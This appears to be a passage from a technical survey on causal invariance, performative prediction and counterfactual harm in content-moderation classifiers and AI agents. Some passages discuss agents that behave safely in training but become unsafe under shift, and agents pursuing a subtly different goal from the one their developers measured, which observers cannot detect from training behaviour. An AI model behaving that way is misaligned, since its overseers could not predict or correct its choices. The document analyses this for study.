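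The obvious reply is to tell the model which rule applies. Song and colleagues did this with PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. They rewarded the model for giving the blocking case a higher score. Its policy shift score rose from 4.8 to 72.1. Much of the gain came from comparing the two cases directly. Without that comparison in training, the model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

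The model got 86.3% of answers right under the kinds of policy it had trained on, but 69.9% under new ones, where Gemini got 78.3%. The new policies were also fairly easy to follow in one respect, because each was an explicit rule about visible features of the image. A forum's unwritten norms about when a joke goes too far are much harder to put into text, and they may change before anyone notices.

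### Judging changes what people do

A harm judge can cause a distribution shift. If a forum starts hiding comments that contain a certain insult, some people will invent a new one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal study of such effects to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. That paper introduced performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict.

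Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Standard learning theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples where it isn't. A website that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers, and the added traffic makes the forecast wrong.

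Moderation can work like the traffic forecast. Suppose that 80% of the comments containing a certain phrase are hostile. A forum trains a filter that gives these comments a score of 80%, and the forum displays higher-scoring comments less prominently. Some hostile posters respond by switching to other wording, so that each point of score lowers the hostile share among comments with the phrase by half a point. The share soon falls to 40%, and the filter's score is then twice the actual share.

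The forum retrains the filter, which now gives the phrase a score of 40%. Hostile posters return, and the share rises to 60%. After further rounds the share is 50%, then 55%, and gradually settles at about 53%. The filter is then performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable filter. Suppose 80% of comments using the phrase are hostile, the forum hides every comment that scores above 50%, and hostile posters abandon the phrase whenever that happens. The first filter scores the phrase at 80%, so they abandon it and the hostile share falls to 10%. The next filter scores it at 10%, so they return and the share goes back to 80%. Each filter is accurate on its training data but becomes wrong once posters respond to it.

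Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that covers both cases. It applies when the training loss curves upwards in every direction and its slope changes smoothly with the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the loss curves, and β measures how fast its slope can change with the data. In short, people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. Posters who all leave at a fixed threshold violate the condition, because a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in the data.

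A stable model may also be a poor one. It has the lowest possible error on the data it produces, but another model might have even lower error on the data that model produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate never contradict them.

This is a problem for invariance training. If developers collect comments from many forums before any forum uses the filter, the data contain no environment in which posters are trying to avoid it. A cue could have the same relation to harm in every forum and lose that relation within a week of the filter's release.

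A stable mechanism can still exist when the data change. The theory assumes one, because D is a fixed function, so using the same model again produces the same data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a model as an intervention and the prediction as a direct cause of the outcome. A forum could likewise include its filter's score among the causes and try to learn how people respond to it. The assumption that D is fixed is doubtful for moderation, though, because posters who have learned a code word still know it after the forum restores an earlier filter.

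Perdomo (2025) gives a more general reply in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that a learner can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many subgroups, even though the predictions influence those outcomes. The result holds no matter how abruptly people react. But it covers only predictions that change outcomes and not inputs, so it wouldn't help with posters who reword their insults.

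Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be useless. Suppose a forum displays the chance that each discussion will turn hostile, and its members' behavior makes the displayed chance accurate. If the forum displays 50% everywhere, half of the discussions turn hostile, so the prediction is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the discussions that turn hostile from those that don't. Displaying 0% everywhere would also be correct, and no discussion would turn hostile. The data support both predictions equally well, so the choice between them depends on what kind of forum people want.

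### Social categories may not be separate causes

A structural causal model assumes that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same, a property called modularity. In the forum example, the link between harm and mentions of the group could change without affecting the moderator's rule. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that modularity fails for social categories such as sex and race.

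Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. A common causal model of the case has three variables and two equations:

- Department := f(Sex)
- Admission := g(Sex, Department)

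To measure direct discrimination, an analyst changes Sex in the second equation while holding Department fixed. This treats sex as a trait that a person has in isolation and that affects where they apply and how the university treats them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is wrong because many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

In chess, by comparison, the ability to move in any direction is part of what makes a piece the queen, not an effect of being the queen. An experiment that gave the queen a pawn's moves while keeping it a queen would make no sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing causal diagrams of sex with constitutive ones. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that constitutive diagrams show how practices, beliefs and social relations make up a category. An analyst could use one to ask how the meaning of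 being a woman would change if, say, certain subjects stopped being associated with women.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem about "what if" questions. In their example, a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 a year. The claim that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000 is fairly clear, but the claim that she would have got it if she hadn't been Latina is much less clear. Someone has to decide whether this other Nora grew up in the same neighbourhood, went to the same school and has the same name. Different choices can give opposite answers, and neither the data nor the algorithm determines which is right.

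The same difficulty affects harm judgements about social groups. A developer might want a classifier to treat a comment the same way whichever group it mentions, and might test this by swapping group names. In one of the racist posts that Sap and colleagues used, the writer asks why there is no white history month. If "white" is changed to "black", the question is about something that already exists in the United States, and the resentment disappears. The swap changes what the comment does because its meaning depends on the history of the two groups, and a model that ignored which group was mentioned would miss this.

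Defenders of causal methods can answer that a well-defined experiment is possible without changing anyone's race or sex. They can change the words in a comment or the name on an application, show both versions to people and compare the responses. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to the usual interpretation of the result, because the name affects readers only through what they associate with the group. But the experiment still shows that the name made a difference.

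Invariance methods also need less than a full causal model. Neither invariant causal prediction nor IRM requires working out what would happen if a person's race were different. The objection applies when someone assumes that the features these methods select are causes and expects them to work in a society where the groups have a different history.

Kasirzadeh and Smart accept that some causal inferences need counterfactuals, but they want people who use counterfactuals about social categories to state their assumptions and value judgements. That demand is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a system could discover the right comparison from data.

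### Separating consequences from norms

The best general reply to these arguments is to split a harm judgement into two parts. A system would first predict what an action will bring about, and then apply a stated norm to decide whether that counts as harm. The first part may be stable across settings even when the second isn't. In symbols, the probability that action a is harmful in setting s under norm n is

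Σ over o of P(o | do(a), s) · h(o, n)

where P(o | do(a), s) is the probability of outcome o if someone carries out the action, and h(o, n) is 1 if the norm counts that outcome as harm and 0 if it doesn't.

A coding agent considering whether to delete a folder might predict a 30% chance that an employee will lose an old draft they still wanted, a 2% chance that the company will lose customer records, and no chance of both. The probability of harm is then 2% at a company whose norm counts only lost customer records as harm, and 32% at one whose norm also counts lost drafts. The agent's knowledge of files and backups is the same at both companies. The norm could also set the default action or level of utility used in definitions of counterfactual harm, so a system judging an unpaid tip would receive the local tipping custom as an input.

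Song and colleagues built their labels similarly. Three AI models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A fixed rule for each policy then turned the answers into a verdict. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the factual questions. This suggests that facts are easier to agree on than verdicts, though the models could have agreed on wrong answers. But these facts were about what an image shows, and it is harder to predict what a comment or a command will lead to.

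The split also requires different training data. Most harm datasets record only a final verdict, which mixes the annotator's expectations about consequences with their norms. Neither ordinary training nor IRM on those verdicts rewards a model for separating the two. To train the first part separately, developers would need records of what happened after people posted comments or ran commands.

With such data, the split would largely answer the argument from changing rules, because a new rule becomes a new input and the system does not have to relearn anything about consequences. The drop in accuracy on new policies is a practical weakness that better models may overcome. Unwritten norms remain a problem because the system still has to infer them from examples.

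The split answers only part of the argument from disagreement. If two people expect the same consequences but object to different ones, the system can apply either person's norm, but someone still has to choose which norm to use. That is a political decision that no training method can make. Consequences and norms are also hard to separate for offensive speech, because whether a joke hurts its readers depends on what they believe is acceptable. The split therefore suits harms such as deleted files and physical injuries better than insults.

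Performative prediction is still a problem after the split, because people's reactions to a judge are among the consequences of using it. A judge that predicts consequences may be harder to evade than one that checks for particular words, since a poster who wants to frighten someone must still write something frightening. But if a forum hides every comment that the judge predicts will cause distress, the forum will never find out which of them would have been harmless.

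The argument about social categories also still holds, because it applies to both the prediction of consequences and the norm. To predict how a remark will affect a Black reader, the system needs to know what being Black means in that reader's society. A norm against attacking people for their race relies on the same social meaning. If a group's position changes, a remark's consequences and the norm that applies to it may change together, so the system can't assume that one will stay fixed while someone updates the other.

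## Can training data identify the right mechanism?

A safety classifier that labels every training comment correctly may have learned to flag threats anywhere, or only in the training forums. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so training accuracy gives no reason to prefer the first, although only the first works in a new forum. Agents raise the same problem, because an agent that stays safe when conditions change can behave in training exactly like one that becomes unsafe.

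Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count how many rules fit a set of examples. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data cover m of the inputs, then k^(n − m) rules fit the data. For example, if 1,000 of 1,030 possible comments are labeled harmful or harmless, then 2^30 rules fit, or about a billion. Exactly half of these rules classify any given unlabeled comment as harmful. Experience with earlier problems doesn't show which rule is right, because the assumption that the next problem will resemble them also goes beyond the data.

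A learning method therefore has to favour some rules over others before it sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that have a short description, given everything already known. That would count against the rule with an exception for new forums, since the exception makes it longer. It wouldn't help a model choose between the rule based on the threat and the rule based on the mention of the minority group, because they are about equally short. Invariance training adds a preference for relations that hold in every training environment, and researchers have worked out some of the conditions under which this preference is enough to identify the right mechanism.

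### More spurious features than environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a simple model. Each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose relation varies. The raw input is a mixture of both. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure can't be due to too few examples.

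When the mixing is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than spurious features, barring some unlikely coincidences. An invented example shows why. Each comment has two spurious features, a score for mentioning the group and a score for swearing. The table gives the average scores of harmful comments. Harmless comments have the same averages with the opposite sign, and every score varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

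| | Forum C | Forum D | Later forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mention score | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average swearing score | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Average sum of the two | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum | 92% | 92% | 8% |

Each score predicts harm better in one training forum than in the other, so IRM would reject either one alone. But in both training forums, the log-odds that a comment is harmful are twice the sum of its two scores, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding the sum to the content features lowers the training error, so IRM uses it and then does badly in the later forum.

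More comments from forums C and D wouldn't help. A third training forum would help if the sum had a different relation to harm there, but a third spurious feature would create new combinations to exploit. By this result, a company with 30 forums could eliminate at most 29 spurious features.

This is still a weaker requirement than the one Arjovsky and colleagues gave for linear models. Under their condition, a model that reads 1,000 numbers per comment and reduces them to 10 features needs about 1,090 environments. With 50 spurious features, Rosenfeld and colleagues need only 51, though they also prove that fewer are not enough.

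The coloured digits were an easy case by this standard, with two environments and one spurious feature. IRM also worked with only two environments for Grunenwald and colleagues, even though the classifier took 768 numbers per text as input. This was probably because they had deliberately varied a single shortcut. Real forums differ in slang, topics, typical comment length and much else at once.

### Rules that are invariant only near the training data

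Language models are not linear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more worrying result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments, but also uses the spurious ones on all other inputs, as an ordinarily trained model would.

This barely raises IRM's penalty. In one version of the construction, with 100 spurious features, the predictor matches the ideal one on all but about 4 in a million training examples, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. Where the two differ, the constructed predictor has the lower error, so it may even score better on IRM's objective. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more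 than 97% of the time.

This is a mathematical version of "safe until conditions change." The proof extends to related methods, including those that penalize variance in the error, such as V-REx. It shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Training that favors simple rules might avoid this solution, because the predictor has to check how familiar an input is before making a prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the problem goes away if the training environments cover the range of future ones, but ordinary training should then do just as well.

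*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a more hopeful result about when invariance in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a few numbers describe each environment, as the mention's accuracy does for the forums. If the probabilities of all the data depend on those numbers through an analytic function (one whose values over any small range determine it everywhere), then invariance across almost any two training environments carries over to the others, at least when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels. The forums meet this condition.

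If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments may be too few. The paper constructs a family of environments numbered from 0 to 1 in which a relation holds for every number below 1/4 and then breaks down, with no sign of the breakdown in the data from below 1/4. The hopeful result also concerns exact invariance, whereas the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct is only very nearly invariant. Distinguishing it from an exactly invariant predictor would take exponentially many examples.

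### When the practical version picks the wrong rule

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, replaces IRM's constraint with a penalty that checks only whether making all the scores more or less confident would reduce the error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that a predictor can pass this check without being invariant.

Suppose the threat agrees with the label 90% of the time in every forum, while the mention agrees 80% of the time in the first training forum, 75% in the second and 10% in a new one. This should be easier than the original problem, because the stable cue now predicts the label better than the mention does in training. The table shows the true chance that a comment is harmful, then each method's estimate. All three methods minimise squared error, and IRMv1 uses a very large penalty.

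| Comment contains | First forum | Second forum | New forum | Ordinary training | IRM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and mention | 97% | 96% | 50% | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Threat only | 69% | 75% | 99% | 72% | 90% | 65% |

IRM ignores the mention and gives both kinds of comment a 90% chance of being harmful. IRMv1 relies on the mention more than ordinary training does. The mention changes its predictions by 33 percentage points, compared with 25 for ordinary training.

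The penalty doesn't detect this because two errors cancel. In the training forums, IRMv1 is slightly too confident about comments with both cues and not confident enough about comments with only the threat. Making every score more confident would improve predictions for the threat-only comments and worsen them for the others by the same amount, so the slope is zero. The content-only predictor also has a slope of zero, but its training loss is higher, at 0.18 in both forums compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for IRMv1.

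In the new forum, the loss is 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1. A model that gave every comment a 50% chance of being harmful would have a loss of 0.50. All three methods still label 90% of comments correctly, because the threat decides which side of 50% a comment's score falls on, but their probabilities are less accurate. If a website automatically removed comments with a score above 95%, it would remove every comment with both cues under IRMv1 or ordinary training, but not under IRM. Half of these comments are harmless in the new forum.

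Adding training forums doesn't help if the mention agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. But the failure was milder in practice than in theory. In neural networks trained on coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. It fell behind more clearly when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

Sampling noise causes a separate problem for the full version of IRM. Suppose the threat agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time in three forums. In a sample of comments, the figures might be 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, so strictly speaking the threat is not invariant either. The paper tests a case like this and finds that exact constraints of the kind behind IRMv1 leave only a predictor that gives every comment a 50% chance. A moderate penalty tolerates some noise, but according to the paper there is no known principled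 way to choose its size.

### Does the text cause the label?

IRM looks for features given which the label is equally likely in every environment. That isn't always the right thing to look for. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) considers features that the environment doesn't influence and works out which statistical pattern they should show. The answer depends on how the data came about:

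- If the label causes the text, the features should be equally common in every environment among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and the environment is linked to the label only through a hidden common cause, the pattern depends on where that common cause acts. In one arrangement, the label should be equally likely given the features, as IRM requires. In another, the features should simply be equally common everywhere.

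Choosing the wrong pattern can lead us to throw away a good feature. In the calmer forum described earlier, only 10% of comments are harmful. If the label causes the text, a threatening comment there is harmful 25% of the time instead of 75%. IRM would discard threats as a feature, even though people write harmful comments the same way in both forums.

Now suppose the text causes the label. A moderator marks 75% of threatening comments and 25% of other comments as harmful, and threats appear in half the comments in one forum and a fifth in another. IRM keeps threats as a predictor because threatening comments are marked harmful at the same rate in both forums. But 75% of the harmful comments in the first forum contain threats, compared with only 43% in the second, so a method that compared comments with the same label would discard threats as a predictor. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious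 Correlations* (2021) warns more generally that a remedy for spurious correlations suited to one causal structure may not work in another.

When people label text for toxicity, the text usually causes the label. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) explains that when people label data by hand, the features determine the recorded label, even if an unrecorded true class produced the features. IRM's constraint suits such labels if annotators in every environment apply the same rule to the same information. The causation runs the other way when the label records the author's intention, because the intention causes the text. This can happen when the comments come from accounts known to belong to a harassment campaign.

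Risk factors cause disease, and disease causes symptoms. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses skin cancer as an example. A model that predicts the cancer only from its causes is invariant, but so is a model that also uses a symptom whose relation to the cancer doesn't shift. The first model leaves out the useful information in the symptom, and the paper warns that invariant models can be so conservative that they predict poorly.

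How the diagnosis was made also matters. If a doctor made it by looking at a photograph of the skin, the photograph caused the label, as with toxicity. If a laboratory confirmed the cancer from a tissue sample, the label reflects the disease, which also caused what the photograph shows. Two datasets with the same photographs and almost the same labels might therefore need different constraints.

IRM can still work when the label causes the text, provided the share of each label is the same in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues treated a film's genre as a cause of its plot description, and met this condition by using equal numbers of thrillers and romances in every environment. A developer can balance training data in the same way, but can't control what share of comments in a future forum will be harmful.

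The direction of causation also affects whether unlabelled data help. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a prediction that such data should help when the features are effects of the label, but not when they are its causes. If that is right, millions of unlabelled comments would teach a model a lot about how people write but little about the rule a moderator uses to label them.

### Recovering hidden causes from text and images

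To use a cue such as "contains a threat", a model first has to infer it from the text. Causal representation learning tries to recover such hidden variables. The main difficulty is that different sets of hidden variables can produce the same data.

Suppose two hidden variables determine each comment: its hostility, H, and its focus on the group, G. They are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mixtures (H + G)/√2 and (H − G)/√2 are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and they determine the comment just as well. Nothing in the data shows whether the real variables are hostility and focus or these two mixtures.

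A known intervention could help distinguish the true hidden variables from the mixtures. Suppose it raises the variance of hostility from 1 to 4 and leaves the focus unchanged. The two mixtures now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. If researchers know that the intervention affected only one hidden variable and that the hidden variables stay independent, they can rule out the mixtures.

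In general, researchers need a text or image that preserves enough information about each hidden variable, and data in which the hidden variables change in ways they understand. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) reviews this research. Most guarantees rely on data from several environments. In the related problem of separating independent sources after an unknown nonlinear mixing, researchers need more environments as the number of sources grows, unless they assume more about the mixing.

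Such interventions are easier to imagine for images than for comments. A robot can move one cup on a table and photograph the result, but replacing a word in a comment may change its hostility, topic and tone at once. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) likewise notes that changing individual pixels in an image is not the same as changing the hidden factors behind them. It adds that a feature with the same position in the model may represent different things in different environments, in which case a measure of its causal importance in one environment doesn't apply in another. Relations that stayed constant in the observed data may also change when someone intervenes. Comment length, for example, could have a stable relation to toxicity without causing it.

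### How many people a treatment harms

Counterfactual harm is harder to identify than an invariant feature. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a randomised trial gives the distributions of outcomes with and without treatment, but doesn't show how each person's outcome with treatment compares with their outcome without it.

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. Let h be the share of patients who are harmed, meaning they would recover untreated but die if treated. This share can't exceed the 20% who die when treated. It could be zero, if everyone who would recover untreated would also recover with treatment. Every value in between is possible, and the table shows three examples.

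| | h = 0% | h = 10% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Recover only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Recover only without treatment | 0% | 10% | 20% |

In each column, 50% recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the general formula is

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

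*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Tian and Pearl (2000). The first two columns are the treatments that Richens and colleagues ask doctors to choose between, so a trial with only these measurements can't tell them apart, however large it is.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that such data reveal the exact share of patients harmed only if, for almost every kind of patient researchers can distinguish, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. Otherwise, researchers can only narrow the range of possible values by measuring more about each patient.

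A test for the allergy to treatment 2 shows how much this can help. In a trial that included the test, half of the allergic patients would recover untreated and all allergic patients would die on the treatment, so it would harm exactly half of them, or 10% of all patients. The test therefore replaces a range of 0 to 20% with a single figure. It also makes the figure less important, because doctors would stop giving the treatment to allergic patients. For treatment 1, which is unrelated to the allergy, the range remains 0 to 20%.

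Better simulators don't necessarily help. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) describes two patient simulators that make identical predictions about each treatment, so a developer who tested them against trial data would find them equally accurate. In both, patients first enter one of three equally likely states of health, and half of those in each state then have a bad outcome. In the first simulator, each patient's outcome is the same whichever state they enter, so changing the treatment harms nobody. In the second, a patient's outcome depends on the state, and changing the treatment always moves the patient to a different state, which harms a third of patients.

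Even the meaning of the figure depends on the table's assumption that each patient's outcome on each treatment is fixed in advance. Suppose instead that every patient has a 50% chance of recovering untreated and an independent 80% chance of recovering with treatment. Then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of patients would recover untreated but die if treated, although the treatment improves everyone's chances. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that almost no treatment has zero harm on this view. A penalty on harm that someone chose assuming fixed outcomes would therefore be stricter than they intended.

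### Causal order from three environments

Montagna and Locatello prove a much more optimistic result. Data from one base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify which variables cause which, and even to answer counterfactual questions. The number of environments doesn't have to grow with the number of variables. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The variables have no causal loops, no hidden common causes, and a separate noise term each. The noise terms are independent of one another.
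- The causal mechanisms are the same in all three environments.
- The mechanisms are smooth and invertible, so the values of the variables determine the values of the noise exactly.
- Variables are statistically independent only where the causal structure implies it.
- The way researchers selected the data doesn't distort the relations between the variables.
- The noise behind every variable has a different distribution in different environments, and the differences don't line up in a particular way that would hide the causal order.

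Answering counterfactual questions also requires the possible noise values to form a single connected region.

The proof compares how quickly the probability of the data changes with each variable in different environments. Because the mechanisms are the same in every environment, part of their contribution cancels out in this comparison. For a variable that causes no others, the rest cancels out in the ratio of two such comparisons, so the ratio depends only on that variable's own noise. The ratio is therefore independent of all the other variables, which identifies the variable as the last in the causal order. The method removes it and repeats the procedure with the variables that remain.

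Montagna and Locatello tested this on artificial data with 3,000 observations per environment. The error in the inferred causal order, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (worst possible), was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20. Existing methods that use a single environment did no better than putting the variables in random order. Montagna and Locatello did not test their algorithm on real data, and they present it mainly as a check on the theory.

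The theorem doesn't contradict the bounds on harm, because a yes-or-no outcome violates the invertibility assumption. If researchers know only that a treated patient recovered, many values of the noise could have produced that outcome, and these values can lead to different outcomes without treatment. The same applies to a label that is either "harmful" or "harmless". A finely graded measure, such as the number of hours someone loses when a file is deleted, comes closer to satisfying that assumption.

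The theorem also assumes that researchers have measured the causal variables themselves, not words or pixels from which a model must recover them. And it conflicts with invariant causal prediction, which assumes that the noise behind the label has the same distribution in every environment, whereas Montagna and Locatello assume that this distribution changes. If moderators were more inconsistent in some forums than in others, for example, the data could fit the theorem but would violate the assumption of invariant causal prediction.

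### Predicting an agent's choices

Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI to show that someone who has only watched an agent in training can't always predict its choices outside training. They also work out when such an observer can rule out a choice. They assume that the agent knows how its decisions turn out in training and always picks the one with the highest expected utility.

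In the example, a second drug holds every new patient's blood pressure at a level that only 40 of every 100 patients in training had. The training data shows that the first treatment succeeds for 20 of these 40 patients and the second for all 40. It doesn't show what would happen to the other 60 if a drug changed their blood pressure. The first treatment could therefore succeed for 20 to 80 of every 100 new patients, and the second for 40 to 100. These ranges overlap, so the AI might prefer either treatment.

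Now suppose 90 patients in training had that level, and the first treatment succeeded for 45 of them and the second for 75. The first could succeed for at most 55 of 100 patients and the second for at least 75, so an observer could be certain the AI won't choose the first. In general, when the treatments don't affect the condition, an observer can rule out a choice for the whole group only if the new condition already held for more than half of the cases in training. Evidence from additional environments can narrow the ranges, for example if some patients had already taken the second drug.

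How much an observer can predict also depends on what the agent knows about the shift. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Giving the agent data on the new patients helps, but not always enough to rule out a choice. When the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rose from 40% to 90% because the new patients were older, their bounds still didn't rule out either treatment.

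The agent may also have learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers measured. In the original example, an observer can be sure that the second treatment's success rate is at most 40 percentage points below the first's. If the observer knows only that at least 90% of the cases the developers count as successes also meet the agent's own measure of success, this limit rises to 64 points. If the two goals have no known connection, it rises to 100, and the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choice from its behaviour in training.

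### What social-harm data can supply

All of these results depend on assumptions, and several depend on more than one. For instance, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) notes that invariant causal prediction requires both no hidden common causes and a fixed mechanism for the label. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how people usually collect data about harmful content.

| Assumption | What needs it | Do social-harm data plausibly meet it? |
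|---|---|---|
| The rule for labelling is the same in every environment | Invariant causal prediction, IRM and V-REx | Sometimes within one website with a written policy, but rarely across communities, whose norms differ |
| No hidden common causes of the features and the label | Invariant causal prediction and the three-environment theorem | Unlikely, since moderators often know things about a poster or a forum that the text leaves out |
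| More environments than spurious features | IRM with linear models | Possible for a short list of known cues, but unlikely for raw text |
| Training environments that cover future ones | Nonlinear models trained with IRM or similar methods | Unlikely where people invent new insults and code words |
| A known causal direction between text and label | Choosing the right kind of invariance | Often, if the dataset's documentation explains who assigned the labels and what they saw |
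| The same share of harmful content everywhere | IRM when the label causes the text | Developers can arrange it in training, but not in use |
| Known changes to single hidden variables | Causal representation learning | Rarely, because rewording a comment usually changes several things at once |
| Invertible mechanisms and noise that shifts for every variable | The three-environment theorem | Not for yes-or-no labels, but possibly for graded measures of damage |
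| A certain outcome under one of the options, for each kind of person | Exact figures for counterfactual harm | Almost never for the effects of speech, but sometimes for actions such as deleting a file that has no backup |
| The new condition already common in training | Ruling out an agent's choices after a shift | Plausible for routine changes, but not for unprecedented ones |

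## Do causal features transfer better in predictions about people?

Most of these assumptions are hard to check on comments, because nobody can list the variables in a text. Records about people are easier to work with because each column has a meaning. A researcher can ask, for example, whether smoking causes diabetes or diabetes causes high blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used such records to test whether models trained on causes perform better in new environments. They found no task on which these models did better.

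### How the features were sorted

The study covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, a model predicts whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year. It is tested on people in New England after training on data from other parts of the United States. In another, a model predicts who is unemployed and is tested on people without a high school diploma.

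Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The larger "arguably causal" set also includes features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may be both its causes and its effects. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The table shows how they sorted the features for diabetes, where the environments are racial groups.

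| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal, in addition to those | 13 | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State of residence |

Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but treatment with insulin can also make people gain weight.

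The strict rule excludes many features. In predicting income, only age, sex, race and place of birth count as causal. Education counts only as arguably causal, because people may need a certain income to pay for college. In predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features count as causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 where the task had enough training environments for methods that compare them. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind and kept the one that performed best on held-out data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models this way and another 468,000 for robustness checks.

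### More features, better predictions

On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

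Causal features didn't even make accuracy more stable. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from old to new environments when models used all features. It dropped less with causal features on only one task, predicting hospital deaths, and there the model predicted that everyone would survive.

The size of the differences varied widely between tasks. On income, accuracy in New England ranged from about 60% for a model that always gives the more common answer to a little over 80% for models using all features. The same range was about 95% to 96% on unemployment and 82.5% to 83.5% on diabetes. The diabetes task is weak evidence about which features transfer, because none of the features predict diabetes well. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without diabetes, even the best models scored only about 56% in the new groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

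Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran the comparison on eight of the datasets and reported average accuracy. They used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and a plain neural network, each with five random combinations of settings.

| Features | XGBoost, old environments | XGBoost, new environment | Neural network, old environments | Neural network, new environment |
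|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

The strict causal set clearly does worse than the full set, but the arguably causal set does nearly as well, and slightly better for the neural network in the new environment. The results are close partly because the arguably causal set leaves out at most three features in five of the 16 tasks, so the two sets could hardly give very different results in those tasks.

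Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features were no more accurate in the training environments than always predicting the more common answer, and on two tasks they were extremely inaccurate in the new environment. But adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks. This can happen because a feature that changes no predictions alone may change them when combined with others. Suppose high blood pressure raises someone's chance of diabetes from 13% to 25%. The best prediction is still "no diabetes", but combined with obesity and age, high blood pressure may push the chance above 50%.

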